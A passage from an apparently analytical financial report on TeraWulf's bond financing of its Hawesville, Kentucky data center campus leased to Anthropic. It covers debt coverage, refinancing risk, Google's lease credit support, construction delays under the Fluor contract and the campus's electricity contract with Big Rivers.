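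Griffin reported in November that TeraWulf already had its share of the money. The Lake Mariner project had a similar balance of debt and equity, the part of the cost that the owners pay themselves. Its $3.2 billion of notes covers about 82% of a total cost of about $3.9 billion. In Kentucky, debt would cover 84% of the cost.

The interest rate will depend partly on how investors feel about AI debt in general. The sale followed a two-month lull in high-yield borrowing for AI projects, according to Ad Valorem. Faisal reported that investors had become choosier, which was pushing up borrowing costs. Fleury declined to predict a rate but said that early feedback was positive and that TeraWulf's first project bond was yielding about 7%. The notes pay 7.75%, but their yield is lower because they now trade slightly above face value. TeraWulf's shares fell about 4% in overnight trading after the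 report.

Investors also have to judge Anthropic's future credit rating. The sale assumes that Anthropic will soon reach investment grade, with Google supporting the rent in the meantime, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026). The investment firm Blackstone has warned its investors that the rating may not come immediately after Anthropic's stock market debut, Faisal reported.

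### How far the rent covers the debt

Lenders usually compare a project's income with its debt payments using the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the year's income after operating costs divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a ratio of 1.0, the project can just make its payments, while at 1.5 it could lose a third of that income and still make them.

The July plan gives a simple illustration. If TeraWulf borrowed $3.5 billion at 7.75% and repaid it in equal instalments over 20 years, it would pay about $350 million a year. Average rent is $950 million a year. If operating costs took 15% of that, about $808 million would remain, and the ratio of that to the debt payments would be about 2.3.

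The assumption about operating costs is reasonable if the tenant pays for electricity. It matches what TeraWulf expected from its Fluidstack leases at Lake Mariner, where it planned on keeping 85% of the rent.

The other assumptions are too favorable. TeraWulf now wants to borrow $5.25 billion, and the rent will start well below its average. The table uses the December amount and three possible interest rates, with the July plan for comparison. All rows assume equal instalments over 20 years and operating costs of 15%. The first full year's rent is the earlier estimate of $730 million.

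| Debt | Interest rate | Yearly payment | Coverage on average rent | Coverage in first full year | Balance after 5 years of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 7.75% | $350 million | 2.31 | 1.77 | $3.04 billion |
| $5.25 billion | 7% | $496 million | 1.63 | 1.25 | $4.51 billion |
| $5.25 billion | 7.75% | $525 million | 1.54 | 1.18 | $4.56 billion |
| $5.25 billion | 9% | $575 million | 1.40 | 1.08 | $4.64 billion |

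Borrowing $5.25 billion uses up most of the safety margin in the early years. At 7.75% interest, the project would have about $95 million left after its first full year of payments. The amount borrowed affects the yearly payment more than the interest rate does. Increasing the debt from $3.5 billion to $5.25 billion adds $175 million a year, while raising the rate from 7% to 9% on the larger sum adds about $80 million.

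TeraWulf can lower its early debt payments by repaying less principal at first and more as the rent rises. If it paid only interest in the first full year, the ratio at 7.75% would be about 1.5. But it would then owe more when the bonds came due.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf took the opposite approach. Fluidstack's leases there run for only ten years, and WULF Compute must repay about $928 million of its $3.2 billion debt by the end of 2029. In 2028 it owes about $299 million of principal and, by this report's arithmetic, roughly $217 million of interest. The Fluidstack leases bring in about $670 million a year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *TeraWulf, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. If 85% of that remains after operating costs, the 2028 coverage ratio is about 1.1. Including rent from Core42, the campus's smaller tenant, raises the ratio to between 1.1 and 1.2.

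### When the bonds fall due before the rent has repaid them

A project with a ratio above 1.0 can pay its instalments but may still be unable to repay the remaining debt when the bonds mature. In the $3.5 billion illustration, about $3.04 billion would remain after five years of payments, because most of each early instalment goes to interest. If the bonds ran for five years, TeraWulf would have to replace nearly all of that with new borrowing. Refinancing risk is the danger that new debt will be very expensive or unavailable at that point.

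The position in Kentucky would be somewhat worse, because the five years start when TeraWulf sells the bonds and full rent starts about a year and a half later. Suppose TeraWulf sells $5.25 billion of bonds in December 2026 and starts repaying them on a 20-year schedule in mid-2028. About $4.8 billion would fall due at the end of 2031, when Anthropic would have paid full rent for only about three and a half years.

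TeraWulf has other large debts to repay around then. About $2.27 billion of the Lake Mariner notes will remain after scheduled repayments and come due in 2030. Together with the three convertible issues and the Kentucky balance, the group would have to repay or refinance about $9.6 billion between February 2030 and May 2032, or 1.6 times its market value in early November 2026. A bad year for the bond market in that period could affect both campuses and the parent.

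A developer with a 20-year lease may choose five-year bonds because high-yield investors generally prefer shorter bonds and because it may not want to lock in a high rate for long. An unfinished building is riskier than a finished one with a paying tenant, so TeraWulf can hope to borrow more cheaply later, particularly if Anthropic has an investment-grade rating by then. It may be able to refinance before the bonds mature. At Lake Mariner, it can redeem the notes from October 2027, three years early, without paying the full compensation for lost interest that applies before then. Similar terms in Kentucky would let it refinance early when conditions are favorable.

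Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't make the project fail. Suppose TeraWulf refinances $4.8 billion at the end of 2031 and repays it over the remaining 16 and a half years of rent. With the rent rising as estimated earlier, the coverage ratio in 2032 would be about 1.2 at an interest rate of 9% and would fall to 1.0 only at about 12%. Below that rate, TeraWulf would still repay its lenders, but the extra interest would reduce its profit.

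The more serious danger is that lenders refuse to refinance at any reasonable price because they doubt that Anthropic will keep paying until the 2040s. TeraWulf could then default on the bonds while Anthropic was still paying its rent. Existing bondholders might agree to extend the debt, since taking over the campus wouldn't give them a better tenant, but they could demand a higher rate or an ownership stake in return.

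### Who loses first

TeraWulf's shareholders take the first losses, followed by the convertible noteholders and the parent's other unsecured creditors. Each project's lenders are the best protected, at least with respect to that project's assets.

The Kentucky bondholders will lend to the company that owns the campus, or to one just above it. The convertible noteholders lent to TeraWulf, which owns shares in its project companies. Those shares are worth something only if a project has money left after paying its own lenders. This puts TeraWulf's creditors behind the project's, an arrangement lawyers call structural subordination.

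Suppose TeraWulf finishes the campus for $6.25 billion, including $5.25 billion from bonds, and has to sell it before repaying any principal. At a price of $5.75 billion, the bondholders get all their money back and the owners lose half of their $1 billion. At $4.5 billion, the owners lose everything and the bondholders lose $750 million, or about 14% of what they lent. Century Aluminum would share the owners' loss through its 6.8% interest.

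In the second case, the convertible noteholders would get nothing from Kentucky, but TeraWulf would still owe them $2.525 billion and own Lake Mariner. The Kentucky bondholders ordinarily couldn't claim Lake Mariner, because it belongs to a different subsidiary and secures a different debt. This separation protects TeraWulf's other creditors from a failure in Kentucky.

But Lake Mariner's rent wouldn't help the convertible noteholders much before 2030. On the figures above, the campus would have only $50 million to $80 million left in 2028 after its debt payments, and WULF Compute has to offer its own noteholders its excess cash before each payment date. TeraWulf's own administrative costs, excluding stock-based pay, were about $26 million in the first quarter of 2026. The convertible noteholders are therefore relying less on rent than on a higher share price, TeraWulf's cash or its ability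 to borrow again.

A completion guarantee would complicate this order. If TeraWulf promised to finish the Kentucky buildings and ran short of money, the project's lenders could claim against TeraWulf, the parent company, as well as the campus, and would compete with the convertible noteholders for its remaining cash. Shareholders could also lose well before any default if TeraWulf issued new shares at a low price to keep construction going.

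### The case for borrowing against a lease

TeraWulf argues that debt is safer when the rent is already under contract. In May Fleury said the company aims "to align long-term financing with contracted cash flows". A developer that builds without a tenant has to guess what customers will want and what they will pay. If the Hawesville campus opened without a tenant, interest on $5.25 billion of bonds at 7.75% would exceed $1 million a day, with no rent to cover it.

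TeraWulf's history supports the argument. As a bitcoin miner in 2021, it borrowed $146 million at 11.5%, and lenders also took shares and warrants. When it renegotiated the loan in 2023, it gave the lenders the right to buy stock equal to 10% of the company at a cent a share, and another 5% at a dollar. In 2025, with leases and Google's support, its subsidiary borrowed 22 times as much at 7.75%, even though general interest rates were much higher than in 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the leases and how much from Google's support.

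Fleury's description applies better to the rent than to the debt. Anthropic is due to pay rent for 20 years, but the bonds reportedly mature after five. The lease protects lenders from an empty building at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that TeraWulf can refinance the bonds in 2031.

The lease also lets TeraWulf borrow far more than it could without one, which offsets some of the safety the lease provides. Suppose a developer without a tenant could borrow only half of the $6.25 billion cost. If the finished campus were worth 40% less than it cost, that developer's lenders could still recover everything by selling it, but the Kentucky project's bondholders would be $1.5 billion short. They are safer as long as Anthropic or Google pays, but if both stop paying, the value of the campus protects them less.

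## What Google's credit support covers

Google has promised to act if Anthropic defaults at Hawesville, but it has not promised to pay the full $19 billion of rent. It made the promise in three credit support agreements, one for each building, on November 4, 2026. Anthropic, TeraWulf and two TeraWulf subsidiaries also signed, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The subsidiaries are Raylan Data, which is Anthropic's landlord, and Justified DataPower, which holds the campus's power contract.

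Each agreement takes effect only when the last data hall in its building reaches its commencement date. If the buildings are the same size, each agreement supports about 134 MW and $6.3 billion of rent.

Google is supporting Anthropic's lease, not TeraWulf's debt. It has to act only if Anthropic misses a payment or becomes bankrupt. If Anthropic paid its rent on time and TeraWulf still couldn't refinance its bonds, Google would owe the bondholders nothing. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026), a Russian trade report, incorrectly described Google as ready to take responsibility if TeraWulf failed to make its payments.

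### How Google can respond to a default

If Anthropic defaults, Google can pay the overdue rent and replace Anthropic as tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead make a termination payment, a single sum that ends the lease and gives Google a right to equity in Raylan.

Press accounts of the Kentucky agreements don't include those conditions or the size of the payment. The best guide is the contract Google signed for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, published as TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025). Fluidstack is the tenant there, and TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela Data is the landlord.

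At Lake Mariner, Google has 30 days after notice of a default to choose between taking over the lease and making the termination payment. It can choose the payment only if the default comes after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment in the halls could draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise it must take over the lease. The notes fall due in October 2030, before six years have passed, so until then Google can avoid a takeover only if the equipment is below that power threshold.

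The equipment test counts the power the servers could draw, so a hall full of idle servers still passes. But a tenant in trouble might never have filled the halls. At Hawesville, Anthropic would probably cut its spending on servers before it stopped paying rent. If the Kentucky agreements contain the same test, Google might be able to refuse a takeover just when the campus is hardest to let.

Google can also put off the decision at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack has missed rent but isn't insolvent. Google then pays whatever rent Fluidstack misses, and Akela has to pursue Fluidstack for the money and pass what it recovers on to Google. If Fluidstack catches up, it keeps its lease. This option suits a tenant with a temporary cash shortage, but it is unclear whether the Kentucky agreements include it.

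The rent may not be secure for the whole term even if Google takes over the lease. Google would owe all the rent as it fell due, but the Lake Mariner contract also gives it an early termination right once it becomes the tenant. The published form leaves the details of that right to a blank exhibit. If Fluidstack breaks the lease in some way other than missing rent or becoming insolvent, Google may take over the lease but doesn't have to.

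Google would have a strong financial reason to prefer the termination payment at Hawesville if it didn't need the space. If Anthropic defaulted five years after full rent began, with Google's support still in force, about $15.2 billion of rent would remain on the rent path estimated earlier. That rent would be worth roughly $8.3 billion at an 8% discount rate. TeraWulf would still owe about $4.6 billion on its bonds if it had been repaying them over 20 years. A termination payment large enough to clear that debt would cost Google little more than half the discounted value of the remaining rent.

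### Who gains from a takeover and who from a termination payment

The best result for both TeraWulf's lenders and its shareholders is for Google to take over the lease. TeraWulf would keep the campus and continue to collect rent from a tenant with excellent credit. ServerNews reported that S&P rates Google's senior unsecured debt AA+, its second-highest grade, and Moody's rates it Aa2, its third-highest. The lenders could have a safer tenant than before the default, at least until Google used any right to leave.

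A termination payment mainly helps the lenders. At Lake Mariner, Google must pay it directly into an account agreed with them, so TeraWulf can't use the money for anything else. The payment could take up to 90 days to arrive, because Google has its 30 days to decide, Akela has up to 45 days after that to send an invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay. If Anthropic's rent stopped for 90 days in the first full year at Hawesville, Raylan would be about $180 million short and would need cash reserves to cover its interest.

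The maximum size of Google's payment determines whether it would clear all the debt. At Lake Mariner, Google supports $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, and TeraWulf's subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of notes. The match suggests that TeraWulf and its banks sized the debt to what Google would pay. But the maximum depends on the termination date, and the published form leaves the schedule of maximums blank, so the payment might not cover all the debt at some dates, or might leave out unpaid interest.

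The lenders also have a claim on the campus, so they lose money only if the payment and the empty campus together are worth less than the debt.

How much TeraWulf keeps depends on how much equity Google receives. At Lake Mariner, Google's share of the landlord equals its payment divided by the total cost of developing the site, including financing. A $3.2 billion payment on a $3.9 billion project would give it 82%. The table applies the same formula to Hawesville, assuming a total cost of $6.25 billion, $5.25 billion of bonds with nothing yet repaid, and a campus worth $3 billion after Anthropic leaves. In this simplified example, the owners, TeraWulf and Century Aluminum, together put in the remaining $1 billion.

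| Google's payment | Google's share of Raylan | Lenders lose | Owners lose | Google loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2.25 billion | $1.00 billion | Nothing |
| $2.00 billion | 32% | $0.25 billion | $1.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| $4.00 billion | 64% | Nothing | $0.37 billion | $2.88 billion |
| $5.25 billion | 84% | Nothing | $0.52 billion | $2.73 billion |

The total loss is $3.25 billion in every row, and the support shifts most of it from the lenders to Google. The owners also do better when the payment is large, because Google's money removes debt that ranks ahead of them. But their gain depends on the Lake Mariner formula. 智东西 reported that Google would have a right to Raylan's equity but did not give a percentage. If Google received all of it, the owners would lose their entire $1 billion in every row where Google pays, though the lenders could still be repaid in full.

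In the table, the owners do slightly better with a $4 billion payment than with $5.25 billion because they keep a larger share of Raylan. At Lake Mariner, the landlord sets the amount, up to the maximum, so it could have a reason to ask Google for less than the lenders would like. Lenders can and should prevent that in their own contract with the landlord and Google.

Shareholders have more to lose if the campus is valuable. Suppose Anthropic failed while demand for AI computing stayed strong, and a new tenant made the campus worth $7 billion. Without Google's involvement, shareholders could repay the $5.25 billion of bonds and keep $1.75 billion. If Google made a $5.25 billion termination payment and received 84% of Raylan, the shareholders' remaining stake would be worth about $1.1 billion. If Google received all the equity, they would have nothing.

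Raylan's equity may not include everything needed to run the campus. According to a TeraWulf filing, Raylan was the borrower on the $500 million bridge loan that TeraWulf arranged in March 2026, and Justified DataPower was a separate "Real Estate Guarantor". If Justified DataPower still holds the land or the power contract, Google would need rights against that company too, because the data center and its power contract would be of little use to separate owners. This is presumably why Justified DataPower signed the support agreements.

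Anthropic loses the buildings after either a takeover or a termination payment. At Lake Mariner, a termination payment releases Fluidstack from everything it owes the landlord, and Anthropic may have negotiated the same protection. But Google could still try to recover the payment from Anthropic, as guarantors normally can. Anthropic benefits mostly before any default, because Google's support makes a landlord more willing to build, and its lenders more willing to finance, a project for a tenant without an investment-grade rating.

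### When the support ends

Faisal reported that Google's support ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. The last halls are due in the second quarter of that year. If both forecasts are right, Google may support a 20-year lease for only a few months. If Anthropic met the rating condition before the last hall in a building opened, support for that building might never begin.

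If the last hall opens at the end of June 2028 and Google's support ends six months later, the support for that building would have been in force for a tenth of the bonds' five-year life. More than $18 billion of the rent would still be due, and the lenders would be relying on Anthropic alone to pay it.

The support is most useful as insurance against Anthropic failing to earn the rating. Investors who buy the bonds in December 2026 don't know how creditworthy Anthropic will be when the buildings open, and Google's support protects them if Anthropic doesn't have a strong rating by then. Although none of the support is in force yet, TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said that such support "strengthens the project's financing profile", Moadel reported.

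A later downgrade could leave the lenders with neither Google's support nor a tenant that has the required rating. Press accounts do not mention any term that would restore the support if Anthropic lost its rating after the three months. Unless the agreements contain such a term, the support ends permanently. The three-month wait protects lenders against a rating that the agencies quickly reverse, but not against a slow decline. If the support ended in late 2028, Anthropic's credit could weaken for about three years before the bonds came due at the end of 2031, and anyone refinancing them would be lending on Anthropic's credit alone.

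Bondholders can ask for their own protection, such as an interest rate that rises if Anthropic is downgraded. Lenders have already sought terms tied to ratings for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in October that the project's debt came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision, which they took as a sign that lenders were nervous. The final terms of the Kentucky bonds will show whether TeraWulf's investors want something similar.

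### What Google charges

Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the Kentucky support, according to Faisal. TeraWulf can recover the cost from Anthropic, its tenant, so Anthropic probably bears most of it. The fee has not been reported. The support should lower the interest on TeraWulf's bonds, but Anthropic would benefit from this only if TeraWulf accepted a lower rent in return.

Google received warrants instead of a fee for supporting Fluidstack's leases at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site. In August 2025 Fluidstack signed two ten-year leases there worth $3.7 billion. Google supported $1.8 billion of the rent and received warrants to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares, 智东西 reported. Within days a third lease raised the contracted revenue to $6.7 billion for more than 360 MW and Google's support to $3.2 billion, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025),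 published by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley. Google's warrants then amounted to about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss, TeraWulf's lawyers on the financing.

These were penny warrants, which let Google buy the shares for almost nothing. At TeraWulf's early November 2026 price of $12.04, the first 41 million shares were worth about $490 million, more than a quarter of the rent Google supported in return. In a similar Texas deal in September 2025, Google supported $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner, and received 5.4% of Cipher's equity (Fortune, 2025).

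| | Lake Mariner, 2025 | Hawesville, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Initial term | 10 years | 20 years |
| Contracted revenue | $6.7 billion | About $19 billion |
| Amount Google supports | $3.2 billion | Not reported |
| What Google receives | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf | Fees from Anthropic and TeraWulf |
| Rating that ends the support | None reported | Strong investment grade, held for three months |
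| Google's stake after a termination payment | Its payment divided by the development cost | A right to Raylan's equity, share not reported |

The $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner is probably the most Google would have to pay to terminate the leases. It doesn't clearly limit what Google would owe after a takeover, when it would be responsible for rent as an ordinary tenant.

The Kentucky terms are better for TeraWulf's shareholders as long as Anthropic pays. A fee doesn't change with the share price, whereas warrants cost existing shareholders more as the price rises. The warrants also make TeraWulf's profits hard to interpret. EconoTimes reported that its third-quarter results for 2026 included a non-cash gain of about $728 million from a fall in the value of warrants, almost ten times its revenue for the quarter. Most of that gain presumably came from Google's warrants.

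### Why Google supports other companies' leases

Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and Anthropic is one of the largest buyers. ServerNews reported that Anthropic has announced a purchase of one million TPUs through Broadcom, with TeraWulf and Cipher supplying data centers for the project and Fluidstack setting up and maintaining the equipment. The chips can't generate revenue without a building and power. TeraWulf and Cipher had the power but needed a stronger company's credit to borrow against, so Google provided its own. 智东西 suggests that Google may be using lease support to win orders for TPU computing.

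The Lake Mariner contract fits this explanation. It begins with Google's wish to "have the option to assume the Fluidstack Lease", which presents the takeover as something Google wants, not just a burden. After a takeover, Google must offer Fluidstack's largest customers up to 12 months of continued access on commercially reasonable terms. The contract also gives Google time to remove from the halls any equipment it owns or buys. If Anthropic is the large customer there, Google could replace a failed Fluidstack and keep Anthropic's servers running.

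That reasoning is weaker at Hawesville, where Anthropic is itself the tenant. After a default, Google would have the building but no guarantee of a customer to fill it. Anthropic also had not announced which chips it would install there, so how many of the servers will use Google's chips is uncertain.

Like Google, Nvidia may support a customer's lease. ServerNews reports that Nscale, a cloud company building a data center for Anthropic, has been looking for a large guarantor and that Nvidia may take the role. A chip supplier has reason to accept more risk than an ordinary guarantor because it also makes money on the chips. It can therefore charge less for its support, or support a tenant that a bank would refuse.

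Google's lease guarantees grew from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to as much as $44 billion in July 2026. Based on the announced amounts, Lake Mariner and Cipher's Texas site would account for $4.6 billion of the September total. The July figure predates the Kentucky agreements and is a maximum, not a forecast of losses. Google pays only if tenants default, and it may then receive a usable building or a stake in one.

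### Whether Google's losses could come together

Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing services, so a failure at Anthropic would hurt Google in several ways at once. Google's investment would lose value, and Anthropic would buy fewer chips and less cloud computing. Landlords would call on Google's guarantees at Hawesville, and possibly also at Lake Mariner and in Texas if Fluidstack depends on Anthropic's business at those sites. An ordinary guarantor tries to avoid this concentration of risk by supporting tenants whose troubles are unrelated.

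The arrangement is also partly circular. Google's credit support helps finance data centers where Anthropic can install Google's chips, and Google records revenue from those chips long before it is clear whether Anthropic can pay the rent for 20 years.

This is much less of a concern for TeraWulf's bondholders than for Google's shareholders. The bondholders need Google to be able to pay, and a company with Google's credit rating could absorb even large losses on its guarantees. If Google took over the lease, it would also owe the rent year by year instead of all at once.

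How much Google would lose depends on why Anthropic failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to competitors, those customers would still need computing, and Google could use the halls itself or rent them out. The power connection alone might make the campus worth having. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Google would probably have spare space in its own data centers and little use for another 401 MW in Kentucky. It would then have good reason to choose the termination payment wherever its contracts allowed, and the equity it received in return would be worth least.

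## Risks before the rent begins

TeraWulf has to pay for most of the Hawesville campus before Anthropic pays much rent. Google's support starts even later, because it begins for each building only when the last hall there opens. Suppose three of a building's four halls open in December 2027, but the fourth is delayed until June 2028. For those six months, Anthropic would owe rent on three halls, and Google would not have to pay if Anthropic defaulted.

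Moadel points out that TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction risk until the rent begins. Fluor, the engineering company building the campus, takes on part of that risk under its contract.

### What a delay would cost

If TeraWulf sells $5.25 billion of bonds at 7.75%, it will owe about $34 million of interest a month whether or not any hall is open. On the earlier rent estimate, the full campus should bring in about $61 million a month at first. A three-month delay to every hall would postpone more than $180 million of rent, and TeraWulf would have to pay about $102 million of interest from its reserves. If each hall's 20-year term starts when the hall opens, TeraWulf would collect the postponed rent in 2048, but the bonds would still fall due on their original date.

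TeraWulf's financing plan seems to leave some room for delays and cost overruns. If the roughly $700 million left unexplained in the earlier estimate were all available, it would barely cover both a 10% cost overrun and the interest for a six-month delay. Some of that money may be meant for other work, so less may be available.

TeraWulf's shareholders would pay first for any further shortfall. If the company gives lenders a completion guarantee, as it did at Lake Mariner, it will have to cover the shortfall with its own cash, more borrowing or a sale of new shares.

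The lenders' risk grows as TeraWulf spends their money on construction. Suppose TeraWulf spends its own $1 billion first and the unspent bond money stays in an account the lenders control. Once TeraWulf has spent $3.25 billion in total, $3 billion of cash is left, and the lenders could recover everything if the half-built campus sold for $2.25 billion. Once all the cash is spent, the campus would have to sell for $5.25 billion. The lenders are most exposed if the project runs out of money shortly before the halls open.

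### How the estimates have changed

In June 2026 TeraWulf told Kentucky's attorney general that it would spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on the campus, and it repeated the figure in its August energy plan. In November it gave a cost per megawatt that implies a total of $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. The midpoint of the range rose by about $650 million. About $300 million of that comes from raising the computing capacity from 370 MW to 401 MW, and about $350 million from a higher cost per megawatt.

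The two estimates may not cover the same work. The earlier one included the buildings and permanent site infrastructure but not the servers. The November figure must also exclude the servers, which alone would cost about $27 million per MW, but Griffin's account doesn't list what it includes. TeraWulf referred to "both contemplated buildings" in late June but was planning three by November. The top of its August range, $10 million per MW, is the bottom of its November range, so the underlying cost may have risen very little. But the new range goes up to $12 million per MW.

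The target for the full campus has slipped from early 2028 to the second quarter of that year. The start date has moved less, if at all. In May TeraWulf (2026) asked Kentucky's utility regulator for a quick decision so that it could begin drawing power in September 2027. That still fits with handing over the first hall in late 2027, since TeraWulf has to power and test a hall before Anthropic can take it.

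### The contract with Fluor

TeraWulf first hired Fluor for engineering, procurement and construction management, according to Big Rivers' *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026). Under that kind of contract, the company designs the project and supervises the work, while the owner usually hires the builders and pays for any overruns. By November, TeraWulf had signed a full engineering, procurement and construction contract with Fluor for all three buildings. In such a contract, one company designs the project, buys the equipment and delivers the finished buildings. If the cooling doesn't fit the building, the owner can hold that company responsible for both the design and the construction.

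TeraWulf's contract with Fluor will include a guaranteed maximum price. Under such a contract, the owner normally pays the contractor's actual costs plus a fee, up to the maximum, and the contractor pays anything above it. If the maximum were $4.4 billion and the work cost $4.8 billion, Fluor would pay the extra $400 million. The maximum usually rises if the owner changes the design or if certain events outside the contractor's control add costs, so TeraWulf would still bear some overruns.

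In early November, TeraWulf and Fluor had not yet agreed on a maximum price, so TeraWulf still carried most of the cost risk. Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's technology chief, said the engineering was about 90% complete and would be finished by December 1. TeraWulf had also secured more than 80% of the equipment with long delivery times and expected to have all of it by the end of the year. Waiting lets Fluor price a nearly finished design and add less for unknowns. But TeraWulf is selling its bonds in December. Unless the companies agree on a price first, investors will be lending against a budget that Fluor has not guaranteed.

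Khan also said the contract includes schedule protections but did not describe them. Builders often agree to pay a fixed sum for each day they are late, up to a limit. Based on the earlier rent estimate, one late building would cost TeraWulf about $670,000 a day in postponed rent. It is unknown whether any payments from Fluor would come close to that amount, and they would stop at the limit even if the delay continued.

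### What Anthropic can do if a building is late

A tenant whose building is late usually has two kinds of remedy. The landlord may owe the tenant rent credits, such as a day of free rent for each day of delay. If the delay passes a final deadline, the tenant may be able to cancel the lease. Accounts of the Hawesville lease don't mention either remedy or give a final deadline.

Rent credits would be expensive but manageable. If one building opened 90 days late and Anthropic received a rent-free day for each day of delay, TeraWulf would wait an extra 90 days for about $60 million of rent and then lose another $60 million permanently.

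Cancellation would be far worse, because Google's support applies only if Anthropic defaults, and a tenant that uses a right to cancel hasn't defaulted. TeraWulf would have a nearly finished building, no tenant and bonds to repay. The final deadline is therefore one of the most important terms for the bondholders, who should ask how many months after June 2028 it falls.

A delay would also hurt Anthropic. It has to order chips for the first halls about a year before the halls open, so if one isn't ready, Anthropic could be paying for chips it has nowhere to install. It would also have to keep buying the more expensive short-term computing that the campus was supposed to replace. So as long as computing stays scarce, Anthropic may prefer to wait out a short delay even if it could cancel.

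### What happened at Lake Mariner

Construction at TeraWulf's New York campus gives some idea of how reliable the company's dates are. The research group Epoch AI tracks the work through satellite images and company statements. In August, Epoch AI predicted in *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) that the last of three buildings would open three months late, partly because the second was going up slowly. The table compares the dates TeraWulf gave in February with what followed.

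| Building | TeraWulf's February target for turning on power | Epoch AI's date for operation | Position in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB3 | Mid-May 2026 | May 2026 | Rent began on July 13 |
| CB4 | Third quarter of 2026 | End of October 2026 | Two of four halls powered; all due by year-end |
| CB5 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | End of March 2027 | Due by the end of March 2027 |

TeraWulf's latest date for CB5 matches Epoch AI's prediction. Some of the apparent delay may come from comparing different events, since TeraWulf's February dates were for turning on the power and its November dates were for opening the building. At CB3, rent began about two months after the power came on. CB4 was still late by TeraWulf's own measure, because only half of its halls had power by early November.

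A similar delay at Hawesville would move the last handover to about September 2028. TeraWulf could probably afford that. The Kentucky project is harder in some respects, because TeraWulf is clearing an old smelter and putting up three buildings within a few months of each other. But Fluor will be responsible for the whole job, and TeraWulf has already ordered most of the equipment with long delivery times.

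TeraWulf has a better record on cost. Lake Mariner is costing about $8.9 million per MW, within its original range of $8 million to $10 million, though about $1 billion was still to be spent at the end of September. The Hawesville estimate is 12% to 35% higher per MW, so TeraWulf has at least not assumed it can match Lake Mariner's cost.

### How the campus will get its electricity

Big Rivers, which owns power stations and transmission lines, will buy the campus's electricity on the wholesale market and supply none from its own stations. It will sell the electricity to Kenergy, the local distribution cooperative, which will resell it to Justified DataPower.

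The wholesale price of electricity can change every hour, and TeraWulf bears that risk. Big Rivers does not have to buy power in advance to limit price swings unless TeraWulf asks it to, according to Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026). A 25% price rise would add about $58 million to the estimated yearly bill of $233 million. If Anthropic reimburses the electricity cost, as seems likely, it will pay most of that increase once the halls are open.

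The site needs little new transmission equipment because the smelter's five lines are still there. Big Rivers will reconnect them to a new TeraWulf substation for about $3.6 million and replace old switchyard equipment for about $7.7 million. TeraWulf has to pay for both in advance. Together they are less than 0.3% of the lowest construction estimate in November.

The power contract, which TeraWulf attached to its energy plan, needs approval from the state regulator, the regional grid operator and the Rural Utilities Service, a federal lender to cooperatives. If those or other conditions remain unmet in September 2027, any party can cancel the contract, unless all the parties have agreed to waive the unmet conditions.

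Once the contract takes effect, any party can also cancel if the campus isn't complete within three years. The deadline is generous because the campus counts as complete as soon as it draws more than 50 MW. The first buildings would have to open more than a year and a half late to miss it.

A missed electricity bill could do damage much faster. After ten days' notice, Kenergy can cut off the power, and either cooperative can end the contract. Without power, the campus would be nearly worthless as a data center. TeraWulf can pledge the contract to its lenders, who would then have good reason to pay an overdue bill themselves.

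The campus will have little backup power when it has to cut its electricity use in a grid emergency. In June, TeraWulf planned 10 MW of emergency generation for network rooms and building systems. That is about 2% of the power the campus may draw, too little to keep Anthropic's servers running. Accounts of the lease also do not state whether Anthropic would still owe rent during such a cut.

### If the campus closes early

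Big Rivers' customers are still paying off costs from the departure of Century's smelters, which were very large power users. Big Rivers has also lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the Hawesville plant closed in 2022. The new contract includes a deposit and minimum charges meant to prevent a repeat.

TeraWulf's deposit must equal twice the highest monthly bill that Big Rivers expects. An average month's power would cost about $19 million, so the deposit should be around $40 million. The exact amount depends on market prices and on how TeraWulf pays for capacity, the right to call on power stations when demand peaks. TeraWulf must either prepay each year's capacity or provide separate security for it. A two-month deposit is about right because TeraWulf could use about 60 days of power without paying. It pays for January's power on February 20, for example, and Kenergy must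 then give ten days' notice before disconnecting. If the debt grows larger than the deposit, Big Rivers can bill TeraWulf every day.

Once the campus uses more than 50 MW, TeraWulf pays the minimum charges as if it were using 482 MW. The charges come to more than $26 million a year and cover transmission and the cooperatives' surcharges, but not the electricity itself. If the first building opened on time and the other two were late, TeraWulf would still owe the minimum charges on the full 482 MW.

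Big Rivers told the attorney general that this minimum lasts six years, for a total of at least $156 million. The contract may keep it in place longer, because TeraWulf can ask for a reduction only after the sixth year and must give at least 18 months' notice.

These protections would help the cooperatives much more if the campus were half empty than if Justified DataPower went bankrupt. If the company failed in its second year, unpaid power bills could use up most of the deposit. The cooperatives would have to seek the remaining minimum charges as damages, and they might collect little if the bondholders had first claim on the campus. The contract sets no separate fee for closing early.

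Even then, other customers would mostly lose money they had hoped to receive. Big Rivers isn't building a power station for the campus, so its customers wouldn't have to pay for an unused one. If its profits exceed a set level, 60% of the excess pays down old costs, including those the smelters left, and 40% reduces bills. An early closure would end TeraWulf's contribution to both. If TeraWulf abandoned the project before the first hall opened, most of these charges would never begin, and Big Rivers would again have five little-used lines.

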